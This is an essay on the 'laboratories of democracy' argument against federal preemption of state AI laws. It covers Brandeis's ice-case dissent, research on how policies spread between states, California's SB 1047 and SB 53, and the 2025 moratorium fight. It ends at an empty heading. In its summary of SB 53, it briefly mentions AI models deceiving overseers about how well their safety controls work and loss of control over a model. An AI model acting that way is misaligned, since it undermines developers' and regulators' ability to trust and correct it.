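# The laboratories-of-democracy argument against federal preemption of state AI laws

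## Brandeis's dissent and the idea of states as laboratories

The laboratories-of-democracy argument is that US states should be free to try their own policies because others can learn from the results. It goes back to Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in a case about ice. In the debate over artificial intelligence, people use it mainly against federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. California state senator Scott Wiener and other supporters of the state's AI bills have made similar arguments, as did opponents of a federal moratorium, proposed in 2025, that would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. People in this debate tend to mix three questions: what Brandeis said, what the Constitution allows, and what Congress should do. The dissent is less useful for answering the last two than its fame suggests.

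### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma passed the Ice Act, which made ice a public utility. Anyone who wanted to make, sell or distribute it needed a licence from the state's Corporation Commission. Existing firms got theirs by applying and paying a fee, but new ones had to prove at a hearing that the town needed more ice. The Commission could refuse them if the licensed plants there already met demand. Operating without a licence was a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $25 for each day.

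The New State Ice Company held a licence and had invested $500,000 in its Oklahoma City business. A man named Liebmann bought land in the same city and began building an ice plant without applying for a licence. The company sued to stop him and lost in two lower courts. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against the company, by six votes to two, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, relied on the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the Court then read as protecting a person's freedom to enter an ordinary trade. He considered the ice business an ordinary trade, like the grocer's or the shoemaker's. He accepted that a state could regulate it to protect public health, but objected that this law kept newcomers out and so fostered monopoly. He also rejected the defense of the law as an experiment, because there were "certain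 essentials of liberty" that no state could give up for the sake of experimenting.

Brandeis dissented, and Justice Harlan Stone joined him. Most of the dissent discusses the ice business, including facts that Oklahoma's legislators might have had in mind, such as the heat, the lack of natural ice and the price of a household refrigerator ($425 on average in 1925). According to testimony in the case, only six or seven localities, with at most 235,000 of the state's roughly two million people, had "a semblance of competition" before the Act. The Commission had been regulating ice companies for 17 years by then. Brandeis concluded only that a legislator could reasonably have thought the licence rule wise, and that judges who overruled the legislature would be acting as a "super-legislature".

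One objection to the rule's economics, from the blog Conversable Economist, is that if large established plants really did produce more cheaply, they had little to fear from a small newcomer. That may well be right about ice, but it does little to weaken the dissent, which is about who gets to decide. Melvin Urofsky, in his *Introduction* to an issue of the Journal of Supreme Court History, notes that many of Brandeis's admirers wondered why a lifelong opponent of monopoly would defend a law that seemed to create one. Brandeis's belief in judicial restraint is a large part of the answer.

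### What the laboratory sentence says

Brandeis's famous line comes in the last paragraph of his dissent. He wrote that one advantage of federalism is that a "single courageous State" can, if its citizens choose, "serve as a laboratory" and try novel experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

Brandeis's argument depends largely on the phrase "without risk to the rest of the country", but he left its meaning unclear. *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law* (2024), by the law professors Golden and Levinson, points out that he could have meant it as a condition, so that only experiments with no effect on other states deserve this indulgence, or as an assumption about state experiments in general. As an assumption it is often false. When Colorado legalised the sale of marijuana, people from neighbouring states could buy it there and take it home, where it was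 still a crime. Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear them. Reading the phrase as a condition is more charitable to Brandeis, but his sentence then covers fewer laws.

Ice met the condition about as well as any product could. According to the dissent, ice plants served a market "narrowly limited in area". Freight was expensive relative to the value of the ice, and part of a carload would melt during the week or more a small town took to use it. If Oklahoma's rule had raised the price of ice, Oklahomans would have paid the increase. Critics of state AI laws say those laws differ because their effects cross state borders.

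Brandeis was asking judges to defer to elected legislatures. A few lines before the laboratory sentence, he wrote that there must be power "in the States and the Nation" to reshape economic institutions by experiment, and the emergency he had in mind, the Depression, was national. He did not ask Congress to leave the states alone, so using the dissent against Congress extends his argument, though not absurdly. If nobody knows which policy works and the way to find out is trial and error, then stopping a trial is a loss whether a court or Congress does it. But Congress is itself an elected legislature and can run experiments of its own, so anyone who quotes Brandeis against a federal statute also has to argue that Congress should defer to the states.

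The phrase "laboratories of democracy" is a later shorthand that, as Golden and Levinson note, appears in no Brandeis opinion. Judges, legal scholars and journalists have since spread it, and by November 2022 more than 3,000 law review articles had cited the ice case for the laboratory idea. Supreme Court justices have turned Brandeis's argument for judicial modesty into an argument for state power. Justice Anthony Kennedy liked to write of states as laboratories for experimentation, and since 2019 Justice Neil Gorsuch has used the metaphor more often than any of his colleagues. In a 2015 decision that the law professors Wiseman and Owen quote, the Court said it had "long recognized" this role of the states.

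The metaphor also implies eventual uniformity, which defenders of state power may not want. Golden and Levinson take this point from the political scientist Alan Tarr. When a laboratory gets a good result, other scientists accept it and disagreement ends, so if states really worked this way, successful policies would spread until every state had the same rule. On that reading, the argument supports variety while the best policy is unknown but gives little reason to oppose a national rule once it is known.

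Oklahoma's ice law began to spread. Brandeis's fourth footnote lists a similar law that Arkansas passed in 1929 and bills introduced in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. Arkansas's supreme court upheld the part of its law that regulated rates, but held that the power to keep newcomers out violated the state constitution. The laboratory argument depends on states learning from each other's results, and the footnote doesn't indicate that any of these states had looked at how Oklahoma's ice trade was faring.

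### Do states behave like laboratories?

Scholars have since asked whether states have any reason to experiment, where their new policies come from, and which states copy which.

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the law professor and economist Rose-Ackerman offered a theoretical analysis of how the desire for reelection affects politicians' willingness to experiment. An untried policy costs money and may fail publicly before the next election, while other states can copy a success without having taken the risk. Cautious governors will therefore wait for another state to go first, and if all governors are cautious, no state will experiment. Voters who favor risk could encourage experiments by gathering in particular states and rewarding bold politicians there, but they do not sort themselves that way. Golden and Levinson report that she concluded state and local governments would conduct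 "few useful experiments". She thought the national government might often do better to hire private firms or use its own agencies than to persuade state politicians to innovate.

Andrews (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, describes later work by the economist Steven Callander on the same temptation to free-ride. In the model that Callander built with Bård Harstad, a state that does experiment may pick a policy whose results are of little use to other states.

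These are deductions from assumptions about what politicians want, and taken alone they predict less innovation than occurs. States do pass new laws, on everything from fracking to sanctuary cities. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken 2021) accepts that state officials are poorly placed to invent policy because they have small budgets, short legislative sessions and little expert staff. It attributes the new ideas to outside networks of interest groups, activists, think tanks and donors, most of them with national aims. These groups supply the research, talking points and bill text, and they put electoral pressure on legislators who hesitate.

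Their main example is Iowa, where Republicans won full control of the state government in the 2016 elections and soon rewrote the law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model legislation. An affiliate of a national association of right-leaning think tanks published briefs supporting the bill, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, pressed lawmakers to pledge support. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a state can be the first to try an idea that none of its officials came up with.

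If national networks write the bills, there is less reason to protect state autonomy as such from preemption, since the picture of local officials solving local problems is largely wrong. But Tyler and Gerken do not conclude that Congress may preempt as it likes. They worry most that a federal government controlled by one party will use its power to shut down experiments in states run by the other. They want courts to set ground rules for that contest, and they count preemption doctrine among the areas that need revising.

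The largest body of evidence on states copying one another comes from *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, by the economists DellaVigna and Kim (2025). They traced 602 state policies across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they took the most similar third of the other states and checked whether more of them had adopted it than chance would predict. They measured similarity separately by location, demographics and presidential vote. For party control, they instead compared each state with those that had the same kind of government (all Republican, all Democratic or divided).

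The resulting score runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 states have passed a law. If five of them are among a given state's 15 nearest neighbours, the score is 0.01, because chance alone would produce about that many. If ten are, the score is 0.998. A statistical model then estimates how much each score changes the odds that the state adopts the law that year.

Up to the 1990s, states mostly followed their neighbours when adopting policies. In the 1970s the coefficient on location was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for presidential vote. By the 2010s the coefficient on location had changed little, to 0.42, while the one on presidential vote had risen to 0.48. Party control was by then the strongest predictor. Where one party held the governorship and both chambers, adoption by other states under the same party had a coefficient of 0.64, which means that a score of one rather than zero on this measure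 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9.

Voters' preferences do not seem to explain the change. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for surveyed policy opinions and migration between states, the coefficient on party control for the last two decades fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the same shift. A state's politics did not predict how early it joined the original programme in the 1960s, but predicted very accurately when it joined the expansion under the Affordable Care Act. Republican states held out longest, even though the federal government paid nearly the whole cost and they had more people who stood to benefit.

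One of their simulations is relevant to any law that starts in California, which tops their list of innovators. They modeled how a hypothetical policy introduced there in 2000 would spread under the patterns of the 1990s and of the 2010s. Under the 1990s patterns, it moved through the West, with some adoptions in Florida and the Northeast. Under the 2010s patterns, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, and became less likely to reach Utah or Arizona.

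This is a problem for the laboratory argument, but it does not refute it. DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of their findings are descriptive and that they could not observe whether most of the policies worked. They could roughly divide the 53 policies they took from economics papers into effective and ineffective ones, and party politics had come to matter more for both kinds. Legislators may still be learning from other states, but only from those they trust. Congress can also study a state's results even if no other state copies the law. But the data do undercut treating a law's spread as evidence that it works, since twenty states may have the same statute simply because the same party controls them. The same caution applies to state AI laws.

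### Preemption, floors and ceilings

States' freedom to experiment also depends on two bodies of law that the ice case did not address, preemption and the dormant commerce clause. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state rules when it acts within its powers. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states keep or pass stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does, while a federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. If a federal law gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious accident, a state could still require a report within five days under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Even where Congress has done nothing, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. They do so under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that judges have inferred from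 Congress's power over interstate commerce. In 2019 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Tennessee law that required two years' residence of anyone seeking a first licence to run a liquor store. Gorsuch dissented, citing Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories.

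## The case for letting states act: Wiener, SB 1047, SB 53 and the 2025 moratorium

Congress has set no minimum standards for frontier models and no limit on how strictly states can regulate them. Frontier models are the most capable AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. California has acted on its own. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote its two main bills on the subject, SB 1047 and SB 53, as a state senator. In November 2026 voters elected him to the US House seat that Nancy Pelosi will vacate in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). He is still a representative-elect, but he may soon have to vote on federal preemption.

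### The two bills

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) summarised the bill's main duties for Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had criticised it. Developers would have to test their largest models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid. If they found such an ability, they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They would also need to be able to shut down any model still in their possession, but not copies they had already released for others to run.

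The California Senate passed SB 1047 by a final vote of 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reports that he objected that it could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. While they worked, Wiener put the two least controversial parts of SB 1047 into a new bill, SB 53: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. After the group published its final report in June 2025, Wiener added disclosure rules that drew on its advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order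 'Outrageous'*, 2026), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, sets out what SB 53 requires. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, though they may redact parts to protect intellectual property. They must report critical safety incidents, such as a major cyberattack or the loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also report when they catch a model giving deceptive information about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break these rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

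Wiener explained how the bills differ in an October 2025 interview on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He called SB 1047 "a liability law" because a developer that skipped the required safety tests would face legal exposure if something bad then happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 is "largely a transparency law". It does not tell a company what its safety policy must contain. He said a developer could even have no policy if it publicly admitted this, but he expected the backlash to deter nearly all developers from doing so.

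The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks a little like trial and error, and Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, praised it as a "legislative learning process". But SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody found out how it worked, and Wiener mostly learned what the governor would sign.

Other states can learn more from SB 53, because it requires companies to publish their safety protocols. The protocols show what companies promise to do, but not whether the law makes a catastrophe less likely, which would be hard to measure anyway because catastrophes are rare. In a February 2026 speech in Washington, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's success, Route Fifty reported.

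### Wiener's argument

Wiener has defended both bills in much the same way since 2024. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **A federal law would be best.** OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and wanted Congress to regulate AI instead. Wiener's reply, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), was that he agreed "ideally Congress would" do it. In KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, he said he would "love to have one unified, federal law".
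2. **Congress has not passed one and probably will not soon.** He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". In Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained of "Congress's continuing paralysis".
3. **States have the power to protect their residents.** In the Lawfare interview he said that states have "broad police power", meaning their general authority to protect public health and safety, and can set rules for any company that does business with them.
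4. **California has led before.** It passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws while Congress passed neither. Wiener added that the state dominates the technology industry and so should lead on safety too.
5. **So California should regulate AI now, and Congress should not stop it without passing adequate rules of its own.**

The second premise matters most, and the facts so far support it. Wiener faults Democrats as well as Republicans. In the Lawfare interview he credited the last Democratic Congress with large climate and infrastructure laws, but said that even Democrats had passed no significant technology regulation since about the 1990s. If he is right, a change of party might not be enough to make Congress act. Still, the premise is a forecast, and Congress could prove it wrong by passing a single statute.

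The third premise concerns what the Constitution allows states to do, not whether Congress should let them do it. Wiener accepts that Congress could take over the whole field and forbid states to add anything. He also asked whether the commerce clause might at some point limit states even without action by Congress, and answered "maybe".

Alan Rozenshtein, the other host, thought California was within its legal rights. But he said that the way a company such as OpenAI builds its next frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and asked, "isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" Wiener replied mainly that Congress does not function, which returns to the argument's second premise. That is a reason for California to act, but it doesn't show that California should decide for Minnesota.

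He also conceded that SB 53 has effects across the country, and his letter to Lofgren shows why a law of this kind must have them. SB 1047 would have covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company could not have escaped the law by moving to Texas. That reach would have put SB 1047 well outside the kind of experiment Brandeis described, one "without risk to the rest of the country". If a Californian rule delayed a useful model, people in every state would have to wait for it.

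The fourth premise shows that California can pass technology laws when Congress doesn't, but not whether those laws did any good.

### Experimenters and backstops

None of Wiener's five steps requires states to learn from one another. People who defend state AI laws often make one of two arguments. One is that several states should experiment with different rules and compare results, because nobody knows yet which rules work. The other is that states should serve as a backstop, because AI is dangerous now, Congress is doing nothing, and somebody has to act.

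The experimenter argument can hold even when Congress is working well, but it depends on some variety among the states and some attention to results. The backstop argument requires neither, because one state is enough if that state is California, where the big developers all want to do business. But it no longer applies once Congress passes a good law.

Wiener relies overwhelmingly on the backstop argument. He does not mention Brandeis or use the phrase "laboratories of democracy" in his letter to Lofgren, his response to the veto or his campaign's AI platform. Frazier brought up the phrase in the Lawfare interview, joking that if states are laboratories of democracy, Wiener is "a PhD-level scientist". Wiener answered by talking about San Francisco and the AI researchers who had come to him with their worries.

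The one exception dates from after his election to Congress. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review and paraphrases him as opposing broad preemption because states serve as laboratories. The summary doesn't mention Brandeis or quote Wiener, so it is weak evidence for his choice of words.

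Wiener may need the experimenter argument more from now on, though. *AI That Benefits Everyone*, published by Scott Wiener's campaign, promises both to create a federal AI safety regulator and to defend "states' right to govern when Washington won't". If he got his regulator, Washington would be governing, so anyone who still wanted states to be free to go further would need a different reason.

He had already offered one in his February 2026 speech, when he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard but should not be the only one, because AI is "constantly evolving" and lawmakers keep learning new things. This is close to arguing for a federal floor that lets states keep experimenting.

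In February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described states as both "laboratories of democracy" and, where Congress had been slow, "regulators of first resort". There is little reason to choose between the two descriptions while Congress does nothing.

### From a ten-year ban to an executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. The House passed the bill on 22 May.

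Forty state attorneys general, both Republicans and Democrats, had already written to congressional leaders to object to the moratorium. They named kinds of state law that they enforce and that the moratorium would endanger, including laws against sexually explicit AI images and deepfakes meant to mislead voters. They also made the backstop argument, that it was irresponsible to block all state action while Congress itself failed to act.

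In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter. They wrote that states had acted on privacy and social media in the long absence of federal action, and could respond to new problems faster than Congress. They also warned that a moratorium would freeze the development of good policy when experiments were most needed.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but is meant only for provisions about federal spending and revenue. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws did not fit, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

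According to LawAI, a legal research institute, supporters then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", limited the condition to new broadband funds and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws. An ordinary fraud statute, for example, could still cover fraud committed with AI.

Even so, some Republicans were unhappy, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that had passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics thought this condition would make the exemptions largely useless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She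 said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy, so a conservative was now making the backstop argument. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium from the bill.

That vote, which Wiener and other opponents of preemption like to cite, makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the compromise had collapsed. The vote shows that this version had no chance of passing, but it is little evidence of how many senators would support a different one. In September the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that preemption might soon return "in a new guise". Wiener told The New Republic that it was like "a Night of the Living Dead".

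The proposal to preempt state AI laws returned in November 2025, when House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. Opposition from both parties kept preemption out of the final text.

President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one pressures states in other ways. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considers too burdensome. States with such laws may lose access to some of their remaining broadband funds. The order also directs presidential advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's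 own purchases of AI.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the clearest use of the experimenter argument shortly before Trump signed. Their essay, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), says that the country needs its "laboratories of democracy" to try different kinds of AI regulation. They thought the states' advantage lay more in speed and closeness to their residents than in size. They were not persuaded by complaints about a patchwork of rules, since makers of cars, toys and food already deal with rules that differ from place to place.

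Their point about speed is stronger than their point about closeness to residents. Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after vetoing SB 1047. Closeness to residents is a better reason for local control over how landlords or employers use AI than over frontier models, which are the same everywhere. Rozenshtein drew roughly this line in the Lawfare interview. He was happy to leave data centers and the use of AI in renting and hiring to the states, but not the development of frontier models.

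### A ban with nothing in its place

In his February 2026 speech, Wiener called both the attempts to revive the moratorium and the executive order's link between AI laws and broadband money "shameful". Route Fifty quotes him as saying it is "absurd, and it's actually outrageous" for Congress to tell the states that it will do nothing and that they may not act either. He also thought the proposals were so broad that they would have wiped out state laws against deepfake revenge porn, though he doubted anyone had intended this.

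A moratorium is the easiest form of preemption to argue against, because critics need to show only that some AI harms call for specific rules and that the moratorium would leave nobody to write them. Their argument doesn't depend on states running good experiments, other states copying the successful ones, or 50 sets of rules being better than one. People who think the laboratory metaphor is mostly a myth can accept this argument, and so can people who want a single national law, as Wiener says he does.

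Critics sometimes exaggerate the gap the 2025 moratorium would have left. LawAI says that it would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation" and replaced it with nothing, but "targeted" matters here because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. A company could still have been sued for negligence or discrimination when its AI hurt someone. The moratorium would have removed laws written specifically for AI, such as SB 53's duty to publish safety protocols. Ordinary law has no good substitute for that duty because it mostly deals with harm after it has happened.

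Supporters of the moratorium replied that they wanted a temporary pause so that Congress could write a national framework before state laws multiplied and companies rebuilt their products around them. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, had proposed such a "learning period" in 2024. Calls for federal leadership continued after the Senate vote. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork of indecision' from state AI laws* (2025) covers a House hearing that September where speakers said the federal government must lead.

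The answer has some force. Once several states have passed detailed laws, officials and advocates in each will defend their own version, which makes a national compromise harder to reach. Supporters of the learning period also cited a precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access.

The tax ban is an awkward precedent for anyone promising that a pause will end, because Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The AI moratorium would also have put no pressure on Congress to finish its framework. Companies would have gotten relief from state laws on the first day, leaving them less reason to accept federal rules. A pause of ten or even five years is also a very long time in AI.

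A pause would be more convincing if it lasted a year or two and ended early when Congress missed a deadline. The experimenter argument would still count against it, because Congress would be designing national rules for frontier models without having seen how any state's rules had worked. Supporters of a pause could reply, perhaps rightly, that a year of published safety protocols wouldn't teach Congress much, but it would probably teach more than a year without them.

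Wiener also said in the Lawfare interview that he did not want Congress to pass a "watered-down ineffective law" and preempt the states with it. Because such a law would set some federal rules, its opponents could not rely on the objection that preemption leaves a regulatory vacuum. They would have to show that the federal rules are too weak, or that states should be free to exceed them even if they are adequate.

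## The case for one national rule: patchwork, spillover and interstate commerce

If Congress writes rules for AI, it will have to decide whether states may go further. Supporters of a single national rule say states should not. They argue that following many state laws is expensive, that the strictest large state ends up governing everyone, and that the Constitution already limits what states may do.

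### The patchwork

Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that AI companies could soon face dozens of definitions of the same legal terms. One state's law might cover any system that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", and another state's might define both phrases differently. Some bills also define "artificial intelligence" differently. A company that sells hiring software nationwide would have to work out, state by state, whether its product counts as high-risk and whether the company counts as a developer or a deployer. Google has lawyers to do this, but a start-up may not, so a rule written with Google in mind can end up protecting Google from competitors.

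The worry isn't confined to industry or to Republicans. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who shared it, including Jared Polis of Colorado, who endorsed a moratorium, and Kathy Hochul of New York, who doubted that differing state rules were "a model for inspiring innovation". (New York has since enacted a frontier AI law anyway.)

Thierer measured the problem by the more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country in 2025, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. But most bills fail, and a company has to follow only the enacted laws that apply to it. States enacted just over 100 AI-related statutes in 2024, according to a summary of an article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts only three states with laws on frontier models, California, New York and Illinois, and all three rely on transparency,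 safety frameworks and incident reports. The number of state AI laws may well keep growing, since ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found states passing more AI rules six months after the president's executive order against them.

Good estimates of the cost are hard to find. The same summary says that complying with AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It gives no method for the figure and doesn't say how many companies would share the cost. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which would save money if the bill failed. Thierer cited two further estimates by the analyst Will Rinehart, but gave Congress no numbers from them.

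Schneier and Sanders replied that other industries already cope with differing rules, and that American AI companies selling in Europe have to follow the EU's AI Act as well as American law. This shows that large companies can comply, but not that compliance is cheap or that a firm with ten employees could manage it. Frontier laws mostly spare small firms because they apply to large developers. Laws on hiring or lending software often cover small firms too, so the patchwork objection is much stronger against those laws.

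### One state's rule for everyone

A company can avoid much of this work by following the strictest state's law everywhere, as long as no state laws conflict. This lowers the cost of compliance but raises a different objection, which uses the laboratory argument against state laws.

The law professor Dan Burk made this objection about the internet in a 1997 article that Thierer quotes. Burk wrote that if all online services adopt the strictest state's rules, no state can experiment with lighter regulation. Even if Texas declines to pass a law like SB 53, Texans will still use models from companies that follow SB 53. Thierer concluded that the laboratory ideal fails when "just one or two large states" in effect set the standard for the whole country.

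At the same hearing, Kevin Frazier, the Lawfare host and a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued that the problem is worse for AI than for most products (*Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). A developer trains a frontier model over several months, at enormous expense, and offers the same model to everyone because it can't afford 50 training runs. If a California law changed what went into that run, people in Ohio would get a different model too, without having voted on the law. Frazier said that Virginia had about a fifth of the nation's population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware.

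Burk is right that spillover prevents a state from testing a lighter rule. But a federal ceiling wouldn't let Texas test one either, because the federal rule would apply there too, and it would also stop California from testing a stricter one.

Spillover also complicates the laboratory argument by making a state law's effects harder to measure. If every large developer follows SB 53 nationwide, no unaffected states remain to compare with California. Researchers could compare companies before and after the law took effect, but AI changes so much within a year that they would struggle to tell which changes the law caused.

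Wiener replies that his bills bind companies that do business in California. This is a fair answer to the charge that the state is regulating companies with no ties to it, but a weaker answer to people in Ohio. A developer could in theory avoid the bills by giving up its Californian customers, but none is likely to.

A better reply is that the objection's strength depends on what a given law requires. Frazier's argument is about laws that change how companies train models. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which they can do without altering their models. Most of its spillover is information, which people in other states get for free. The objection applied more strongly to SB 1047, whose duty to reduce catastrophic dangers could have changed the models or delayed their release.

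### Building a model and using one

Thierer and Frazier both want Congress to regulate how companies develop AI and states to regulate how people use it. Frazier's *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) turns this idea into a model bill. Development, which he calls "AI innovation", covers designing and training a model and deciding how to release it. Use means applying a model to a particular activity within a state, such as teaching, health care or policing. Under the bill, states could enforce laws on development only with a federal waiver for three years. State laws on use would stand unless they effectively dictated how companies build or distribute models.

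Frazier is open to state experiments but argues that most state laws aren't experiments, because an experiment needs a hypothesis, data and an analysis of the results, while laws tend to stay on the books whatever happens. He wants the federal government to tie funding or technical help to expiry dates and data collection. He also wants a national clearinghouse to compare states' findings. He praised SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions and called it an outlier, although his bill would probably have suspended it. The clearinghouse is a good idea even for people who reject his preemption clause, because states are more likely to learn from each other if somebody is responsible for collecting the results.

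Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host, draws the line in much the same place, but he is arguing about what Congress should do, not what the Constitution requires.

The line between development and use is hard to apply. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of identifiable people. The law targets a use, but it binds the companies that provide the tools, and they may have to change their products to comply. Ordinary consumer law can also reach development. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. Thierer and Frazier would both let states keep general laws of this kind, yet the attorneys general are using them to ask state courts to examine how a frontier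 developer tests its models.

Letting states regulate how AI is used also does little to reduce the patchwork. Most of the confusing definitions that Thierer listed come from laws on use, and those are the laws most likely to apply to small firms. His partial answer is for Congress to bar states from requiring bias audits and impact assessments, and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help states agree on common terms.

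### Pigs, models and the commerce clause

Frazier believes that the Constitution itself bars states from regulating frontier models. The usual legal argument for that conclusion relies on the dormant commerce clause, and it has been difficult to make since 2023.

When a state law doesn't discriminate against outsiders, courts apply a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. The law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits" (Beveridge & Diamond, *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause Protections Against Regulation of Business*). This wording favors the states because "putative" benefits are those a law is supposed to bring, and a burden that only slightly outweighs them isn't clearly excessive.

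*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law against selling certain pork from pigs bred in stalls so small that the breeding pigs could not "lie down, stand up, or turn around", according to the Court's opinion as reproduced in Introduction to Constitutional Law's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California farms produce almost no pork, so farmers elsewhere bore nearly all the cost. Even so, the producers conceded that the law put the same burdens on farms inside and outside the state. They argued instead for an "almost per se" bar on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*.

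All the justices rejected that rule. After *Ross*, an extraterritorial effect does not by itself make a state law unconstitutional. The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, but less decisively. The justices wrote five opinions, in which six justices supported keeping the test and four would have let the producers' claim under it go forward.

Frazier told Congress that *Ross* doesn't fit AI because "a pig is a pig". A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest differently, while a developer can't divide a training run between states. The difference is real, but it may not help much in court. The justices rejected the proposed bar on extraterritorial effects in general, not only for goods that producers can keep separate. Frazier's point would matter more under *Pike*, as evidence that a law on training imposes a heavy burden on interstate commerce.

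SB 53 would very probably survive both arguments. Its effect on other states isn't enough to invalidate it. It doesn't favor Californian companies, and it a heavy share of its burden falls on them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. Publishing a protocol and reporting incidents costs little compared with training a frontier model. The benefits are uncertain, but a challenger would have to show that the burden clearly exceeds them. SB 1047 would have been a closer case, because a court could have counted delays in releasing models as part of the burden. A law that regulated how developers train their models would be even more vulnerable.

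Trump's executive order nevertheless relied on the commerce clause as one ground for suing states. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the order "at odds" with how the doctrine has evolved. Frazier (2026) has since made a broader case in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. He reads more than a century of Supreme Court decisions as forbidding states to obstruct the conditions a national market requires. Judges may come to agree, but they would have to expand an area of law that the Court narrowed in 2023.

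### The lawsuits so far

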